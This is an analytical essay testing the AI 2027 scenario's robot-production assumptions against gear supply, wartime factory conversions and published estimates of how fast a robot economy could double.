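Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Epoch AI's sample robot has fairly simple hands, while the current Optimus has about 50 actuators (motors with their gearing) in each hand. If most manufacturers built hands like those of Optimus, a humanoid might need three times as many reducers. If the extra reducers were all strain wave gears, today's output of about 12 million a year would be enough for only 18,000 humanoids a month, and existing suppliers may not be able to make gears small enough for fingers in such numbers. Many of the scenario's robots would presumably need such hands to match human dexterity by May 2028. But better software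 might compensate for simpler hardware, as some robotics companies have found with plain grippers, and warehouse work doesn't need full dexterity.

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, because their tolerances are in micrometres rather than nanometres and factories can make them without clean rooms. Chinese companies are investing heavily in production and accepting low margins, and they work close to both their own suppliers and the robot makers. Epoch AI expects existing plans to at least double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. It thinks a rise of 10 to 30 times is plausible in a demand shock, a sudden jump in demand of the kind that wars produce. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year, a range that includes the scenario's 12 million.

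The difficulty is that OpenBrain has only until mid-2028, while Epoch AI envisions about three years of expansion under ordinary human managers, with parts shortages starting to ease only after about the first year. Even if existing plans had doubled supply by then, it would still have to grow another twelvefold in under five months. The race ending is a little easier because it allows until the end of 2028.

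Buying reducers would also be a political problem, because the fastest-growing makers are in China and the scenario has America and China racing to build robot armies in 2028. OpenBrain could hardly rely on Chinese gears, but it could buy from Japan, where many of the established makers are, or convert American factories that make car transmissions. Those factories already cut gears in huge numbers, but generally to looser tolerances. OpenBrain could also ask its AIs to design a robot with fewer reducers, using large motors to drive some joints directly. This adds weight, but a robot that works beside an assembly line doesn't need to be light.

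### Robots that need few of these gears

The limit applies to humanoids, but the scenario's million robots a month include many other machines. With today's supply of reducers, at most about 4% of them could be humanoids. If supply grew tenfold in time, the share could rise to about 42%.

Building four-legged robots would hardly help OpenBrain reach a million robots a month. The same supply of gears would allow about 63,000 of them a month, and any that OpenBrain built would use gears that humanoids need. Industrial arms also depend heavily on precision reducers.

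Driverless cars and lorries largely avoid the problem, because their wheels don't need joints like a humanoid's. Car factories can also make them with the least conversion, since most of the parts and equipment stay the same. But each one uses as much factory capacity as an ordinary car, so a tenth of the industry would make at most about 100,000 a month.

Heavy machine tools and assembly-line equipment vary too much for a single estimate. Some contain few or no precision reducers, but many weigh more than a car, and for those the calculation by weight gives fewer than one machine per car.

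A million robots a month would be easiest to reach if most of them were drones. A typical drone's motors drive its propellers directly, so it needs no reducers, and producers can expand without purpose-built factories, as they did in Ukraine. Epoch AI names propellers and possibly chips as the main limits on components, and considers propellers much easier to scale up than reducers. The world already makes more than a million drones a month, so the target would be well within reach by mid-2028, and OpenBrain would hardly need the car factories. But drones can do little of the lifting and fitting involved in building a factory, and most of the new robots in AI 2027 work in factories and on construction sites.

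## Wartime production and the assumed fivefold speed-up

AI 2027 bases its estimate of how quickly car factories could switch to making robots on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car plants to make planes and tanks and redirected raw materials and transport to supply them. The scenario describes "something similar, except faster". A footnote puts the conversion at about five times wartime speed, assuming a million superintelligences run it.

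The fivefold speed-up is a guess, and the resulting estimate also depends a good deal on which wartime conversion is used as the baseline, because those conversions went at very different speeds.

### How long wartime conversions took

Cadillac was one of the quickest to start. According to the New Cadillac Database, a site on the history of the make, the company received an order for 75 light tanks in November 1941 and stopped making cars on 5 February 1942. It delivered its first tank 55 days later and its second 17 days after that. Large numbers came later, so the delivery date of a first unit is poor evidence of how soon a factory can reach full output.

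General Motors' aircraft division is a better match for the scenario because it refitted car plants to make a very different product. In January 1942 the company grouped five East Coast factories, which had made bodies, batteries, fittings and finished cars, to build a fighter and a torpedo bomber that Grumman had designed for the Navy. Workers took out the conveyors, ovens and presses, and at the plant in Linden, New Jersey, they raised the roof by 26 feet. Grumman wouldn't share its subcontractors, so General Motors had to find its own. The division completed its first fighter in September 1942, eight months after it began, and its first torpedo bomber, assembled from Grumman's parts, in November. It built three torpedo bombers in all of 1942, 75 in June 1943 and 215 that November. Monthly output peaked at 400 in March 1945.

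Scott Alexander uses the example of Willow Run, Ford's bomber plant in Michigan. In January 1941 Ford's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the company that designed the B-24 bomber and thought its methods hopelessly slow. He stayed up until four in the morning in a hotel room sketching a plant that would finish a bomber every hour, as Sherman and Shackman recount in *Willow Run's Glory Days*. The table gives the dates from their history and how long each stage would have taken at five times the speed.

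| Date | Stage at Willow Run | Months since the plan | At five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1941 | Sorensen sketches the plan | 0 | 0 |
| April 1941 | Ford breaks ground | 3 | 0.6 |
| November 1941 | Production begins | 10 | 2 |
| September 1942 | First bomber leaves the line | 20 | 4 |
| January 1943 | 31 bombers in the month | 24 | 4.8 |
| June 1943 | 190 in the month | 29 | 5.8 |
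| Early 1944 | 453 in the month, about one per working hour | 38–39 | 7.7 |

(Sherman and Shackman date the record month to March 1944. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum's account, has April.)

The slowdown ending allows four to five months between the announcement of the zones and production of a million robots a month. At a fivefold speed-up, that corresponds to 20 to 25 months of wartime work. General Motors was making 215 torpedo bombers a month after 22 months, just over half its eventual peak. Willow Run was making 31 bombers a month after 24 months, or 7% of its peak. Fitting Willow Run's whole climb to peak production into four and a half months would require a speed-up of more than eightfold. The race ending is much more consistent with the wartime record, since it leaves about a year after superintelligence arrives.

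Ford built Willow Run from scratch on a farm, after 300 men had cleared a 100-acre woodlot. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast the day AI 2027 came out, Alexander described the wartime bomber plants as converted car factories, which is wrong for Willow Run. The mistake probably matters less than it seems to, because Ford took only seven months to go from breaking ground to starting production, and then more than two years to reach full output. OpenBrain could skip most of the seven months by buying an existing plant, but it would still have to spend the two years increasing output.

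The work took two years for several reasons. The B-24 had no usable blueprints, and its designers fitted the major parts individually, so no two planes were quite alike. Ford had 900 people working day and night to design the tooling for an aircraft with 1,225,000 parts. The plane needed more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine new car models would. Workers couldn't find a room within fifteen miles of the plant. The government also kept changing the design, and each change forced Ford to make slow and expensive alterations to the assembly line, according to The Henry Ford.

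Alexander called the episode "a comedy of errors" and expects superintelligences to avoid most of it. This seems right for the blueprints and tool design, since a large AI workforce could finish the drawing work of 900 people very quickly. It would help less with cutting 30,000 dies from steel. Design changes might even become a bigger problem, because AI in the scenario keeps inventing better robots, and every improvement is a reason to alter a production line that has only just started to run well. A superintelligent manager would presumably foresee this, but would still have to choose between making better robots and making more of them.

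General Motors later converted the same building much faster. It took over Willow Run in 1953, after a fire destroyed its transmission plant in Livonia, and was making automatic transmissions there twelve weeks later. But it had already been mass-producing them. The wartime cases are a better guide for a product that nobody has mass-produced.

### Wartime growth rates

Epoch AI compiled annual production multipliers for whole industries before and after a sudden jump in demand. A multiplier of 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The last column of the table gives the equivalent doubling time in months, which is 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln m for a multiplier of m.

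| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time of output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 5.6 months |
| US fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8.1 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 12.8 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 15.7 months |
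| World output of first-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

The rubber figure looks the most impressive partly because the industry started from almost nothing, and it still took four years to build with enormous government funding. A small base also makes the growth in drone production look more impressive. Kokotajlo, speaking to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, cited Ukraine's rise from perhaps a few hundred drones a year to several million as an example of what motivated humans can do. Epoch AI's multiplier for the war in Ukraine is the lowest in the table, probably because it measures worldwide production.

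Growth also slowed as the war went on. American factories made 282 heavy bombers in 1941, 2,513 in 1942, 9,574 in 1943 and 15,057 in 1944, so output grew 8.9-fold, then 3.8-fold, then 1.6-fold. Fighter output grew 2.7-fold, 2.2-fold and 1.6-fold over the same years. Epoch AI's figure of 2.8 for fighters is therefore close to fighter growth in the best year of the American war effort. The slowdown was partly deliberate, since by 1944 the armed forces were getting the planes they wanted. A robot economy with ever-growing demand for robots wouldn't slow down for that reason.

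Epoch AI is unsure whether these cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots. A machine that could do most manual work would attract more money than any wartime programme, but wartime governments could order industries to change over. General Motors had idle plants in early 1942 because the US government had cut back car production, whereas OpenBrain has to buy its factories while Americans still want cars.

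The wartime benchmark depends on an arms race as well as on the technology. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, found it hardest to believe that governments would treat robots as a wartime priority. She argued that companies could already convert car factories to other uses but don't, because it isn't worth their while. Kokotajlo replied that a country without a robot army would expect to lose wars to a country with one, and that investors who had already made fortunes from superintelligence would be eager to fund the next step. International regulation could slow things down, but he didn't expect any.

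### Where the factor of five comes from

In January 2025, about three months before AI 2027 came out, Kokotajlo commented on Todd's post about scaling up robots. He first imagined a world without superintelligence in which everybody had decided that humanoids were the key to winning a war. After a brief look at the data, he thought that wartime production of combat aircraft had grown tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled every year. He guessed that humanoid production would grow tenfold a year "for a couple years", which would take it from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years.

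Kokotajlo then suggested that a superintelligence with two decades of data from carmakers, SpaceX and robot companies might need only a week to work out how to refit existing factories. The refit might take six months and bring production to about a million robots a year. Humans alone would need two years for the same hundredfold increase, so the AI-run programme is four times as fast. Kokotajlo's overall guess was that production would reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence, compared with five years for humans, a fivefold speed-up.

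SpaceX also provided some evidence for a fivefold speed-up, since it seemed to be moving about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence should be at least as far above Elon Musk as Musk is above a typical competitor. Todd had already guessed in his post that superintelligence could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than any in history, and he replied that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible.

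The human half of the comment doesn't quite add up. Growing from 10,000 to a billion takes five consecutive years of tenfold growth, but the wartime pattern that Kokotajlo described would supply one or two. With two tenfold years followed by three doublings, production would reach

10,000 × 10² × 2³ = 8 million a year

which is 125 times less than a billion. Todd made a gentler version of this point in reply, noting that wartime producers hadn't quite managed tenfold growth for five years running.

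AI 2027's figure of 12 million robots a year is about one-eightieth of the comment's billion, even though it includes machines of every kind and the comment was only about humanoids. The scenario does not explain the difference. It kept the comment's speed-up factor but dropped its production estimate, which was sensible because that estimate relied on the five years of tenfold growth.

After publication, Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours a fuller argument for the fivefold speed-up. The best industrial managers seem much better than very good ones, who are noticeably better than average ones. If a physical limit on speed were close, the best managers would be bunched just below it. They aren't, so it is probably possible to go faster than they do. Kokotajlo supposed that Musk can transform an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, and that a superintelligence could do it at least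 twice as fast as Musk. That makes at least four times as fast, which led to the guess of "maybe five times faster". Kokotajlo conceded that there is no data on how quickly different people can transform an economy.

The spread between managers is decent evidence that ordinary firms work well below the physical limit. It is weaker evidence about how far the best firm is from that limit, because that firm could already be close to it. The rocket comparison is also between the most successful company in an industry and a famously slow one. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, objected that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments and unexpected failures to get from a small rocket to a very large one.

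On the podcast, however, Alexander said the team had estimated that "if everything goes right", superintelligence could do the job three times faster than the wartime bomber conversions, cutting three years to about one. That fits the race ending's schedule. The two factors may have different baselines, since a conversion five times faster than a typical wartime one would be less than five times faster than the quickest. But the team published a factor of five and defended a factor of three on the same day, which suggests that neither number is firm. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander admitted to being sceptical that superintelligence could do in one year what 1940s bureaucrats did in three, but had only "vague heuristics" to set against the other forecasters' work.

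Patel also pointed out that a bomber was much simpler than a humanoid robot. Alexander answered that 1940s factories were much simpler too. Both claims are true, and it is hard to say which difference matters more.

### What superintelligent managers would do

In the scenario, AIs speed up the work by coaching every worker and following up with every supplier. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that, with this coaching, OpenBrain could hire people who knew nothing about construction. Ford had to run classrooms for new riveters at Willow Run, but much of that training could take place on the job with AI coaching.

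Alexander illustrates the mechanism with SpaceX, where Musk is said to press workers constantly about why a part is late and whether they can make it faster. Musk can do this for only a few parts at a time. If a rocket has 10,000 parts in its supply chain, a company with a million AI managers can assign one to do this full-time for each part.

The AIs would still need experiments, but Kokotajlo argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that they would learn more from each one than humans do. Alexander added that better simulations could replace many physical tests. Engineers who now do half their work in simulation might do 90% of it there, then build and test only the most promising designs.

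AI 2027 cites one real example of exceptionally fast construction. According to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Elon Musk built Colossus, one of the world's largest datacentres, in about 10% of the usual time. The AI Futures Project takes this "with a massive grain of salt" and says it would otherwise have projected much faster growth. If Musk really were ten times faster than normal, and superintelligences were ten times faster than Musk, they would build a hundred times faster than normal.

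The caution was justified, because the 19 days often quoted for Colossus cover only the time from the arrival of the first rack of servers to the start of training. Musk's company xAI took 122 days to install the first 100,000 chips in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. By xAI's account, the original estimate was 24 months, so the build was about six times faster than expected, close to the scenario's fivefold speed-up. But xAI was filling an existing building with finished machines from a supplier that already made them in large numbers. A robot factory needs specialised equipment and a supply of parts that hardly exists yet.

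Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, estimates how much more humans could produce under AI direction. It multiplies three gains:

- About 2 times from more productive workers. Studies within firms find that the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- About 3 times from better-run organisations, because top firms are roughly three times as productive as the average firm.
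- About 2 times from additional manual workers, as people whose office jobs have gone to AI move into physical work.

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to "about 10X". This is a one-time increase in output, so growth would slow once firms had made the improvements. Still, a tenfold increase would be exactly enough to raise production in AI 2027 from 100,000 robots a month to a million without more factories.

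Car plants would probably gain less than this. They are among the best-organised workplaces in the economy, so few could become three times as productive. Adding workers raises output only if the machines can keep up or the plant has idle shifts to fill. Multiplying the first two gains may also count some of the advantage twice, since top firms are productive partly because they hire good workers. A twofold or threefold gain would be less surprising than a tenfold one.

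### How much faster than wartime the robots would have to go

Epoch AI's wartime rates make it possible to check whether a factor of five is enough. If production grows by a multiplier m each year under human managers, and superintelligences make the same process run k times faster, then after t years production is

N = N0 × m^(k × t)

where N0 is the starting rate. Rearranging gives the speed-up that a target requires:

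k = ln(N ÷ N0) ÷ (t × ln m)

For the starting rate, I use an Epoch AI illustration in which the world makes about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. The target of 12 million a year is 60 times as many. Reaching it in twelve months requires a speed-up (k) of 4.09 ÷ (1 × 1.03), or about 4, over the wartime fighter rate, or 2.7 over the faster tank rate. The race ending therefore fits within a fivefold speed-up on either measure, and Alexander's threefold speed-up is enough if the tank rate is the right baseline for robots.

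The slowdown ending allows about five months, from the start of February to the end of June 2028. Production would have to grow at 9.5 times the fighter rate or 6.6 times the tank rate, doubling every 26 days. A fivefold speed-up would fall well short. At five times the fighter rate, production would reach 1.7 million robots a year by the end of June, or about 140,000 a month. At five times the tank rate, it would reach about 380,000 a month.

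The result depends heavily on the starting rate, and 200,000 humanoids may be the wrong one. The scenario's million includes other machines, so a fair starting rate might also include the world's 570,000 robotic arms a year and the 500,000 four-legged robots a year in Epoch AI's illustration for the end of 2027. But the slowdown ending's figure seems to be for America alone, which would lower the starting rate. The first row below assumes that America makes a tenth of the world's humanoids.

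| Starting production per year | Growth needed | Speed-up for 12 months (fighter rate / tank rate) | Speed-up for 5 months (fighter rate / tank rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 humanoids (America only) | 600 times | 6.2 / 4.3 | 14.9 / 10.3 |
| 200,000 humanoids | 60 times | 4.0 / 2.7 | 9.5 / 6.6 |
| 770,000 humanoids and arms | 16 times | 2.7 / 1.8 | 6.4 / 4.4 |
| 1.27 million humanoids, arms and four-legged robots | 9 times | 2.2 / 1.5 | 5.2 / 3.6 |

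A fivefold speed-up is enough for the race ending in every case except the one that starts from American production alone and grows at the fighter rate. For the slowdown ending, it is enough only if robots are defined broadly, the starting point is worldwide production, and growth matches that of tanks. Counting drones in the starting production would remove the shortfall, since the world already makes more than a million drones a month.

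Smooth exponential growth is also an optimistic assumption for such a short period. A plant being converted makes nothing for weeks or months and then starts slowly, as Willow Run did, so production would have to rise even faster once the lines were running. In the slowdown ending, the full speed-up could hardly apply from the first day, because superintelligence does not arrive until April.

### Delays that management may not shorten

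One objection is that some parts of a conversion can't be sped up. Toolmakers need time to build a press, ships need time to deliver it, and engineers can only find out whether a joint survives 1,000 hours of use by running it for a long while. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate about when AI could sustain itself, the more sceptical speaker points to Waymo, whose driverless cars basically work but will still need years to replace most taxis. The speaker expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable humanoid prototype and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. Those totals are much larger than the scenario's 12 million a year, so the disagreement about 2028 is smaller than it first appears, but the speaker still expects scaling up to take years, while the scenario has it taking months.

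Kokotajlo answers that the historical record already includes such delays. Wartime managers also had to wait for machine tools, train workers and deal with regulations, and they still finished in a few years. In his view, anyone who thinks superintelligence can overcome obstacles faster than humans should apply the speed-up to the whole process. The comparison between SpaceX and Blue Origin supports the same argument, because the two companies face the same physics and suppliers, so the gap between them shows how much of the delay comes from management. When Rodriguez asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would hold things back, Kokotajlo said, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027."

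Wartime figures already include delays at their wartime length. This answers the claim that AI 2027 overlooks bottlenecks, but it doesn't show that five is the right factor. Dividing the total time by five assumes that every delay shrinks along with the rest of the work. Suppose a conversion takes 20 months under human managers, including 4 months of waiting that nobody can shorten. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, the conversion would take 4 months, so the speed-up could not exceed five. With 6 months of unavoidable waiting, the limit would be about 3.3.

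More generally, if a fraction f of the original schedule is fixed and the rest runs s times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

If a tenth of the schedule is fixed, AI would have to do everything else nine times faster to achieve a fivefold speed-up overall. If a fifth is fixed, it would have to do everything else infinitely fast. Alexander's factor of three is much easier to reach, and is possible as long as less than a third of the schedule is fixed.

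Most waits can be shortened somewhat. A manager with OpenBrain's money can outbid other customers for a nearly finished machine, order equipment before the design is final, or test a thousand joints at once to find the weak ones sooner. All of this costs more, and the cost rises steeply as the time gets shorter. Forethought expects "very large cost penalties" for building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two, and thinks that doing it at all would probably take significant technological progress. Refitting a plant in a few months would be less extreme.

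Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that pointing to a specific shortage would be a better objection than citing bottlenecks in general. People had suggested particular minerals, such as lithium, but none of those he looked into came close to changing the scenario. The precision gears in robot joints are a more serious candidate for such a shortage, because their supply would have to grow many times over within months.

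## How the one-year doubling time was reached

The doubling time of about a year in AI 2027 applies to the whole robot economy, excluding outside trade. In that year, the robots would have to build a second copy of everything they depend on, including mines, power plants, chip factories and the machine tools that make other machine tools.

AI 2027 chose the one-year doubling time by comparison rather than calculation. It lists several things that grow or reproduce at known speeds, discusses which of them a robot economy might resemble, and settles on one year.

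### The reference points

| Reference point in AI 2027 | Time | What the time measures |
|---|---|---|
| World economy | About 20 years | Doubling of the value of goods and services |
| Fast-growing countries such as China | Under 10 years | The same, for one country |
| Modern car factory | Under a year | Making its own weight in cars |
| Plants and insects | Sometimes weeks | Doubling of a population |
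| Bacteria and other microbes | Hours | Doubling of a population |

Human economies are a poor guide to how fast a robot economy could double. The fastest growth that large countries have sustained is about 7.2% a year, which doubles an economy in ten years. Forethought points out that only a small fraction of today's factories and machines make more factories and machines, and that all of them need human operators. A robot economy could put most of its output into growth and build its own workers.

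The car factory is the first item on the list that resembles machines reproducing. Based on it, AI 2027 suggests that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year, but adds that this might be far too slow, given how fast plants and insects multiply. Even insects might be too slow a comparison, because an insect has to carry everything it needs for reproduction in one body, while an economy can divide the work among specialised factories. The most extreme example is an engineered alga that doubles twice a day and covers the oceans in two months. Starting from one cell a hundredth of a millimetre across, this would take about 82 doublings, or 41 days, which is within the two months given.

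Twenty years is nearly 15,000 times as long as half a day, so the list allows almost any answer. The geometric mean of those two figures is about two months, but the authors chose a figure close to the car factory's. This seems sensible for 2028, since they expect robots to match insects only "eventually", after a great deal of invention. But the choice is a judgement, and they compare themselves to the steam engine's inventors trying to guess how quickly a modern car factory would make its own weight in cars.

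AI 2027 also says that economic growth in its scenario speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years. A twenty-year doubling time would then fall to 20 ÷ 10^1.5 years, or about 7.6 months. Trade with humans and later improvements probably explain the difference from "about a year".

### A car factory's weight in cars

The car factory is the only reference point the authors work out themselves. They use Tesla's plant in Shanghai, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor and makes 750,000 vehicles a year, mostly two models that weigh about two tons each. They have no figure for the plant's weight, so they base their estimate on the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor.

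Weight per square foot: 365,000 ÷ 2,770,000 = 0.13 tons

Weight of the plant: 0.13 × 4,500,000 = about 0.6 million tons

Weight of cars made in a year: 750,000 × 2 = 1.5 million tons

Time to make its own weight: 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4 years, or about five months

AI 2027 concludes that the plant probably weighs "well less than a million tons", and so makes more than its own weight each year. It doesn't calculate how long this takes, but even a plant weighing a full million tons would take only eight months to make its own weight.

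Using a skyscraper as a stand-in for a car plant probably overstates the plant's weight, because a tower needs a much stronger frame than a low building. The calculation also leaves out the presses, robots and conveyors. But for the plant to need a whole year, it would have to weigh 1.5 million tons, and the missing equipment would have to average more than two tons per square metre of floor.

The choice of plant matters more. The Shanghai plant makes about 0.17 vehicles per square foot a year, while Epoch AI gives 0.1 for car factories in general. At Epoch AI's rate, a plant of the same size and weight would make 450,000 cars a year and take about eight months to produce its own weight in cars. That is still under a year, so the claim about car factories is sound.

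### Why a ton of cars is not a ton of factory

The Shanghai plant makes cars, but to reproduce itself it would have to make stamping presses, welding robots, paint shops and a building to put them in. Many of these are harder to make per ton than a car, because they need greater precision and are produced in small numbers. On the other hand, most of a factory's weight is probably concrete and structural steel, which take far less work per ton than a car. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and it can't be determined from a comparison by weight.

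The bigger problem is that the plant buys its steel, aluminium, glass, chips, tyres and electricity, and much of its work consists of shaping and assembling materials and parts made elsewhere. A self-sufficient robot economy would also have to copy the factories, mines and power stations that supply them. If, for illustration, the suppliers' plants weighed three times as much as the car factory, the whole chain would weigh 2.4 million tons and still produce 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so making its own weight would take 19 months instead of five.

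Building a factory also takes time. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical analysis discussed below, gives the construction time of the same Shanghai plant as 168 days, or about five and a half months, and treats this as current best practice. That is slightly longer than the plant needs to make its own weight in cars.

AI 2027 doesn't make any of these corrections explicitly. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to "about a year" leaves a margin of more than a factor of two for them, but the text doesn't say whether that was the purpose.

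AI 2027 doesn't expect raw materials to run out for the robot economy, which can rely on human mines at first. By the time the economy outgrows those mines, the scenario expects superintelligences to have found new deposits and invented better ways to exploit them, such as robots that mine the seabed.

### Forethought's first estimate: what factories add

In May 2025, seven weeks after AI 2027 came out, Forethought published two estimates of how fast the number of robots could double at first. Both assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to direct it. They measure in money instead of weight, which deals with some of the problems above.

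The first estimate compares the value that factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Value added is a factory's sales minus the cost of the materials, parts and power it bought. If factories worth a billion dollars add a billion dollars of value a year, and all of that value takes the form of new factories, the stock of factories could double in about a year.

Forethought applies this to the whole of American manufacturing in 2022, using figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the government agency that compiles the national accounts. The note gives value added as $2.6bn and physical capital as $5.4bn. Both must be slips for trillions, since American plants assemble over 10 million vehicles a year, and these alone would sell for more than $300 billion at $30,000 each. The slip doesn't affect the result, because it cancels out in the division:

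5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

(The note's summary table also has the formulas for both estimates upside down, with value added divided by capital, but the worked examples divide the right way round.)

This division assumes that new factories contribute nothing until the doubling is complete. If they started producing as soon as workers finished them, growth would compound at 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 48% a year, and capital would double in ln 2 ÷ 0.48 years, or about 17 months. If a tenth of the capital also wore out each year, net growth would fall to 38% and the doubling time would rise to 22 months. Two years is a fair round number for the doubling time.

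Forethought then considers what the calculation leaves out. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but Forethought treats this as a small factor because determined builders have built them faster. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would have to replace it at some expense. Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to outweigh that.

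The largest adjustment is for better management. Forethought thinks that putting superhumanly smart and motivated AIs in charge could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from about two years to between six months and one year. Its estimates of the gains from better workers and better-run firms multiply to a factor of six, but it considered that too aggressive given how hard it is to build new factories quickly. It concludes that the doubling time would be "roughly 1 year or less".

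### Forethought's second estimate: what a robot earns

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, so it would earn $240,000. At a cost of $100,000 per robot:

100,000 ÷ 240,000 = 0.42 years, or five months

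The result depends directly on the robot's price. Forethought's range of $30,000 to $150,000 would put the payback time between six weeks and seven and a half months.

Five months is too short because the $100,000 covers only a small share of the factory's cost. A manufacturer normally spreads that cost over about ten years of production. A robot population that doubles every year would need a second set of factories after one year, so each robot's share of the factory's cost would be ten times as large. With a two-year doubling time, it would be five times as large.

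Forethought does this step in words, but it is easy to write down. Let T be the doubling time in years and s the share of the robot's present cost that pays for factories and equipment. The robots can double in time T if their earnings cover the higher cost:

240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − s + s × 10 ÷ T)

T is 1.1 years if factories make up a fifth of the cost, about 1.5 years if they make up half, and 2.0 years if they make up all of it. This agrees with Forethought, which raises its estimate to one or two years at this point, partly because rushing factory construction is very expensive.

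Finally, Forethought lowers the estimate again because AI would do the work of engineers and managers almost for free. Their wages are part of the price of a robot today, and if their work accounts for half the cost, Forethought says the doubling time would halve, to about a year or less. This slightly overstates the reduction, because with a shorter doubling time each robot has to cover more of the factory's cost. Halving all the costs in the equation reduces the doubling time to between 0.7 and 1.4 years, so "about a year" is a reasonable summary, but "or less" is less certain.

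Forethought gives this second method less weight than the first and reports its result inconsistently. The main text of the note puts the initial doubling time "on the order of a year", which matches the first method's answer, but the appendix with the calculations concludes with "a few years". The appendix also mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

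### Counting the whole supply chain

Neither of Forethought's methods covers the whole supply chain. Manufacturing figures leave out mines and power stations, and a power station may need much more capital than a factory for each dollar of output. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) fills this gap with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables show the equipment and buildings each industry uses.

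With these tables, it is possible to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could keep growing if it reinvested everything it made. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how. In a simplified form, the condition is

x = Ax + dBx + gBx

Here x lists what each industry produces in a year. A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, B gives the equipment and buildings needed to produce it, d is the rate at which this capital wears out, and g is the growth rate. All output goes into supplying other industries, replacing worn-out capital or adding new capital.

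The bought-in supplies strongly affect how fast an industry can double. Suppose an industry needs one unit of capital for each unit of yearly output, and a tenth of its capital wears out each year. If it uses no supplies, it can put 90% of its output into growth and double in about nine months. If supplies take half its output, only 40% is left for growth, and doubling takes 21 months.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. This estimate is the best support for the scenario's figure because it includes the steel, chips and power that the weight calculation leaves out. It also assumes no superintelligence and no new technology, so AI 2027 could argue that its economy should be faster.

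*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's analysis, has a central growth rate of 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.788, or about ten and a half months. This assumes that factories run as intensively as they could in a national emergency. In a pessimistic case, with factories running at their present intensity and robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy doubles in just over two years. As the economy grows and mining gets harder, copper, nickel, lead and zinc might need two or three times as much capital per ton, but this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

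The price of robots affects the doubling time much less than Forethought's second method suggests. In the technical analysis, a $30,000 robot that replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in about six weeks, yet the economy still takes most of a year to double. Even free labour would not make it much faster, because factories and heavy equipment would still need time to produce more of the same. The payback time indicates how eager investors would be to buy robots, but it is a poor measure of how fast the economy can grow.

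Chips are more contested. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that doubling production of the most advanced chips every year might be the main bottleneck, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The reply was that chips make up only a small part of the capital required, and that an economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants at once. The reader wasn't convinced that money could solve the problem, and a shortage of one specialised machine can easily go unnoticed in aggregate tables.

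Energy could also slow the first doublings. In a discussion of Forethought's note, one commenter cited studies in which a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy needed to make another. An economy that ran only on such panels could hardly double in a year, and would take longer if it used some of the energy for anything else. Another commenter replied that no law of physics requires replication to take that long, since some plants double within days. That is a good answer for the distant future but not for 2028. A young robot economy could avoid the limit by burning fossil fuels. Binder expects that without them, doubling times would be closer to two years than one.

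All these figures depend on how much of its output the economy reinvests. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Forethought's note implicitly assumes 100% reinvestment, and doublings would take five times as long if today's split continued, according to a reply on its authors' behalf. Binder's model gives a doubling time of 20 months when half of output goes into growth. Since the zones in AI 2027's race ending also make weapons and consumer goods, a closed economy run that way would probably take somewhat more than a year to double, unless superintelligence sped up growth enough to compensate.

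Binder's rate also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries, with far more machinery and metal production than America has now. The scenario applies its one-year figure to zones that are perhaps six months old and unlikely to have that mix yet.

### How independent the estimates are

| Method | First result | Main adjustments | Final figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a car factory (AI 2027) | 5 months | None stated | About a year |
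| Value added against capital (Forethought) | 2 years | Better management by AI | About a year or less |
| A robot's earnings against its cost (Forethought) | 5 months | Cost of new factories, then cheaper AI labour | About a year or less |
| Input-output tables (Binder) | About a year | Construction time | Well under two years |

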